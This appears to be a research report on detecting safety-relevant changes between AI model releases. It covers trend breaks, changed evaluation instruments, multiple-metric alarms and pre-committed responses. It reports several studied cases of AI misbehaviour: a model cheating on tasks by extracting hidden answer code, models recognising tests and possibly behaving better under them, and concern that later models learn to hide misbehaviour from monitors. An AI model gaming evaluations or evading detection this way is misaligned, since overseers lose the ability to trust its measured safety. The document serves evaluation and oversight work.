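The same surprise d gives a larger ratio if the gap g is shorter. Frontier models on Epoch's public index typically lie about 1.2 points above or below their trend of 14 points a year. Noise of that size can double the measured slope over a short gap even if the underlying trend hasn't changed.

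| Gap between the models | Gain expected on the old trend | Chance that noise at least doubles the slope | Slope ratio if the new model is 5.8 points above the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 25% | 6.0 |
| 2 months | 2.3 points | 8% | 3.5 |
| 4 months | 4.7 points | 0.3% | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 14 points | practically 0 | 1.4 |

*Illustration: trend of 14 points a year, independent normal scatter of 1.2 points per model. The last column assumes that the previous model lies on the trend.*

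Mythos Preview came out about two months after Opus 4.6. By this arithmetic, 5.8 points above the trend would give a ratio of 3.5 if the break is placed at Opus 4.6, and a much lower ratio if it is placed at an earlier model. Much of the range from 1.86 to 4.3 may therefore come from dividing a single large gain by different lengths of time.

Mythos Preview's distance above the old line is a more stable measure because it doesn't depend on where the analyst puts the break. That distance is 5.8 points, or about five months of progress at 13.6 points a year. If Anthropic's models scatter around their line as much as the industry's frontier models do, the next model's score should fall within about 3.7 points of a line fitted to eight earlier models 95% of the time. On that assumption, Mythos Preview was a real departure from the trend, although the large error bars on its score make this less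 certain.

Even a real departure from the trend could be a single jump, after which progress continues at the old rate from a higher level. We can't distinguish that from a lasting change of slope with data from only one model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd likewise thought Anthropic might be driving an acceleration but that it was too early to tell.

Scores from later frontier models can distinguish a single jump from a doubling of the slope. After a single jump, they should stay about 5.8 points above the old trend line. If the slope has doubled, the gap should grow by about 1.2 points a month. With a scatter of 1.2 points per model and a well-established old trend, two models have to be about four months apart for an 80% chance of detecting that growth. Both must be frontier models, which rules out Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

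## What an alarm or its absence shows

An alarm shows that the recorded scores changed by more than noise usually changes them. To conclude that the risk rose, a developer also has to assume that the measuring instrument stayed the same, that the metric still tracks the risk, and that nobody picked this signal out of many. A quiet chart needs assumptions too, because it is evidence of unchanged risk only if a real rise would have shown up in the metric. (Numbers about the developer with 500 prompts are again illustrative.)

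### A changed instrument

The instrument is everything between the model and the score, including the prompts, the software, the judge and the formula. A formula alone can move a series. METR computes a model's time horizon by fitting its results to the curve

P(success) = σ[β (log h − log t)]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, where P is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 3, 2026, the fit also contained a penalty on large values of β, which METR (2026) describes as a mistake. The penalty made every curve too flat. A strong model solves most of the tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the horizon. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Comparing a model scored after that date with values published before it could therefore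 have shown a decline caused only by the correction.

The formula can also lower a model's horizon when the model succeeds on more tasks. If METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon would drop from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could then be steeper.

In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's result for the model depends on how it counts cheating attempts.

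| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

Sticking to the usual rule doesn't fully solve this. All three rules give about the same answer for models that hardly ever cheat, so the choice doesn't matter until a model cheats often. The usual rule also depends on catching the cheating. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, staff, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. A model that cheated just as often but hid it better would get a longer horizon.

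### Building a bridge

If the measurement method changed between two model versions, the developer can check whether that caused the shift by measuring both versions with both methods. Suppose the developer replaced the judge between the third and fourth versions, and the recorded rate rose from 1.8% to 4.0%. If the developer kept the replies from both versions, each judge can label both sets.

| | Old judge | New judge |
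|---|---|---|
| Third version | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Fourth version | 2.6% | 4.0% |

*Illustration.*

The rise is 0.8 points with either judge, so the change of judge accounts for the other 1.4 points. If the rate with the old judge had been 1.8% for both versions, the rise would appear only in the new judge's labels, and somebody would have to read the replies on which the judges disagree.

METR (2026) did something similar in January, when it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and switched to new testing software. It ran five models on the old tasks and three on the new tasks, each with both the old and new software. The software made little difference. On the new tasks, for example, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

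The change of tasks mattered more. Under the new setup, the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates cover slightly different sets of models. An analyst who computed a slope ratio using old scores for old models and new scores for new ones would have mistaken part of the effect of the new setup for faster progress.

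Bridging gets harder as providers retire old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Of the rest, some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend, some were no longer available, and the oldest would have needed major software changes. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR kept the old values and joined them to the new series, so the effect of the new tasks on those models' values is unknown.

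The best precaution is to test old models on the new instrument before they are retired. METR ran the new tasks on an early GPT-4 version and o1-preview shortly before those models were retired. Saved replies let a new judge score a retired model, but they can't show how the model would have answered new prompts. A developer can also keep an open model as a permanent reference, but one reference isn't enough if the new instrument lowers the scores of weak models and raises those of strong ones, as METR's did.

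### A shift that reasoning hid

A metric can also stop tracking the risk even when the measurement method stays the same. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers each, varying only the share that were subtly harmful. Each copy then answered the questions about taking unneeded resources or access, both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Harmful share of training answers | Shift, reasoning on | Shift, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading |
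|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

*Shifts in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice. The last column gives the movement in the activations as a share of the movement at 100% harmful. From Kaplan.*

With reasoning on, the 75% model looked unchanged, and the data ruled out a shift of more than about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when it reasoned first. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would not have discovered this by asking more questions.

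In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift, reducing it at 75% from 21 points to 5. The reasoning was usually cut off before the model had finished. Misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in under 2% of replies, so the model doesn't seem to have planned misaligned behavior and then concealed it. One possible explanation Kaplan gives is that the training data contained no reasoning, so training may have changed mainly the model's direct answers.

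The chart's lack of an alarm was accurate for customers who always leave reasoning on, because the tested behaviour had hardly changed for them. But operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money, and for their users the risk had risen a lot. A developer whose customers can change this setting needs a chart for each mode. It is unknown how far the result carries over to larger models, and most of the training mixtures had only one run.

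The internal reading had the opposite fault, since a chart of it could have raised an alarm after harmless training. Training on correct advice alone shifted the reading about twice as much as the harmful content did when it was added, but didn't make the model less aligned on these questions.

### Test scores and real use

Even the direction of a change on a safety test may not carry over to ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive deployments. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before got the direction right in 7 of 13 cases. This is close to chance, but with so few cases the true hit rate could be anywhere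 from about 25% to 81%.

Replaying real conversations was right in 12 of the 13 cases. In this method, researchers take a conversation with the previous model, stop at one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. The method is not reliable for every behaviour. For a type of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, it forecast 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Averaged over all 20 categories, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change. Replay seems most useful for large shifts, which a safety team most needs to forecast correctly.

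### Models that recognise tests

Models can behave differently in tests than in real use because they can often tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked which were tests. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. These results show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not whether they notice unprompted or behave differently as a result.

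Counting how often a model mentions being tested probably understates how often it notices. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the activations of six open models distinguished test prompts from real ones. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test gave no sign of this, and the activations barely predicted which replies would. Frequent mentions can also make test results unreliable. The paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model for this reason.

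If recognising a test improved every version's behaviour by the same amount, the effect would cancel out in a comparison between versions. If newer versions recognise tests more often, as Li and colleagues' results suggest they can, the score may stay level while behaviour in real use gets worse.

### Training aimed at the metric

The absence of an alarm is weakest as evidence when training has targeted the metric itself. Such training reinforces whatever improves the score, and a model can improve its score by becoming safer in general or only on prompts like those in the test.

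MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work Kaplan summarises, saw the second outcome. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training became misaligned on six evaluations, including one for sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made its chat results look aligned again, so a chart of chat scores would have shown a problem and then a full recovery, but the model was still misaligned when it worked as an agent.

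Training on prompts similar to those in the battery can make the absence of an alarm weaker evidence of safety. With the earlier alarm limit of 15 unsafe replies, a version causes no alarm 92% of the time at a 2% unsafe rate and 10% of the time at 4%. A developer who had given a rise to 4% a 20% chance should lower that to about 3% if there is no alarm. But if such training lets a version with a 4% unsafe rate in real use pass the battery 80% of the time, the absence of an alarm lowers the estimate only to 18%.

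In practice it can be hard to tell which of the two has happened. OpenAI followed its o3 model through training and found that explicit recognition of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples during a stage that contained no alignment training. In a test that pressured the model to falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at a late checkpoint from that stage to 0.7% in the released model, which had also had safety training. Reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to leave that reasoning unwritten. OpenAI says it is still working on a way to distinguish the two.

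METR has a similar worry about models that come after GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found reassuring in one respect because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because those models could have learned to evade detection. METR says that ruling this out would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

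There is also evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour only a little. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representation of being tested. This modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere, according to the system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports hints of test recognition with "only modest behavioral effects".

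Kaplan also looked for signs that the model behaved differently when questions looked like tests. Two judge models rated the questions about 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test, but across the 30 questions about resources, answers to the more test-like ones drifted no less than answers to the others. This is somewhat reassuring about unintended drift, though nearly all the questions looked like tests and Kaplan had no real user questions for comparison. Kaplan is also reassured that the model talked about being tested most often, on 75% of prompts, in a condition that produced no shift. That evidence seems weaker, since a model that behaved well because it noticed the test would give the same result.

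Even a modest effect of recognition could hide all of a rise from 2% to 4%, since that change is also modest.

### Thirty metrics at once

A developer who tracks 30 independent metrics, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per release, will get at least one false alarm in 26% of releases, since 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26. With six releases a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 84%. An alarm on "one of our metrics" is therefore much weaker evidence than an alarm on a metric the developer chose beforehand.

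The strictest common remedy for false alarms across many metrics divides the permitted error among them. With 30 metrics, keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% means testing each metric at 5%/30, or 0.17%. A shift that a test at the 1% level would catch 80% of the time is then caught only 59% of the time.

False-discovery control is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which may be the more useful quantity for a team that investigates each one. The usual method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, works as follows for m metrics and a tolerated share q:

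1. Compute a p-value for each metric and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with kq/m.
3. Find the largest k that passes, and raise an alarm for the k metrics with the smallest p-values.

With 30 metrics and q = 10%, the limits are 0.33%, 0.67%, 1.0%, 1.33% and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.5%, 0.9% and 4%, and all the larger ones exceed their limits, the developer raises three alarms. The guarantee holds for independent metrics and for many kinds of positive correlation, which matters because safety metrics often share prompts or a judge.

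When only one metric has shifted, false-discovery control is more likely to miss it than a 1% test is. If the test had an 80% chance of catching the shift, false-discovery control would have about a two-thirds chance. If ten metrics had shifted by that much, the limits would loosen and false-discovery control would catch about 90% of them. It is therefore worst at catching a shift confined to one serious harm. The developer can set separate limits in advance for a few critical metrics, such as help with weapons, and apply false-discovery control to the rest.

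No correction works if the developer leaves out some of the comparisons. A developer who tries several judges, baselines or categories and reports the most striking result is also selecting, even if the report contains only one chart. Kaplan's preliminary run shows how much such results can shrink. Kaplan had picked out two drops. The one on unneeded resources went from 18 points to 12, and the one on accepting oversight went from about 16 points to under 3 with new questions, which was within the noise.

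### Responding to an alarm

The new questions exposed the shrinkage, and a developer should likewise repeat the test on fresh prompts after an alarm. Rerunning the original 500 prompts would average out randomness in the replies but keep any peculiarities of those prompts. Suppose 15 unsafe replies trigger a repeat with 500 fresh prompts, and the alarm stands only if these also produce 15 or more. An unchanged version with a 2% rate would fail both rounds about 0.7% of the time, and a version with a 4% rate 81% of the time. A single round with a stricter limit of 20 gives slightly fewer false alarms but catches the worse version only 53% of the time. The second round adds little testing, because only one unchanged version in 12 needs it.

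A metric may shift because the fresh prompts are harder than the old ones, or because the server or judge has changed since the baseline. To check for this, the developer needs a frozen control, usually the previous version, that answers the same fresh prompts on the same day with the same settings and judge. Kaplan ran the unmodified model in every session for this purpose. A customer who can't freeze a provider's model can at least run a stored open model alongside it to detect a change in the judge or the test software.

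The developer should decide what to do about each outcome before seeing any of them.

| New version on fresh prompts | Frozen control | Likely explanation | Action fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still worse than the baseline | At its usual rate | The new version is less safe on such requests | Hold or withdraw the version |
| Worse than the baseline | Also worse | Harder prompts or a changed instrument | Bridge, rescore and repeat |
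| Back at the baseline | At its usual rate | Chance, or a weakness limited to the original prompts | Read the failed replies, then decide on release |

*Illustration.*

Williams and colleagues provide a partial example of this. They fixed their graders and their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and they disclose that they had updated their method after the model's release. However, they did not commit in advance to any actions.

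Committing to an action beforehand matters because an unwelcome alarm is easy to explain away. Somebody has probably updated a judge, a server or a prompt between any two releases, and a team with a launch date will be tempted to blame that update. If the rule is written in advance, the team can cancel the alarm only when a bridge or a frozen control shows that a change in the instrument caused it. The rule should also say what happens if these checks are unfinished on launch day, and the safer default is to wait.
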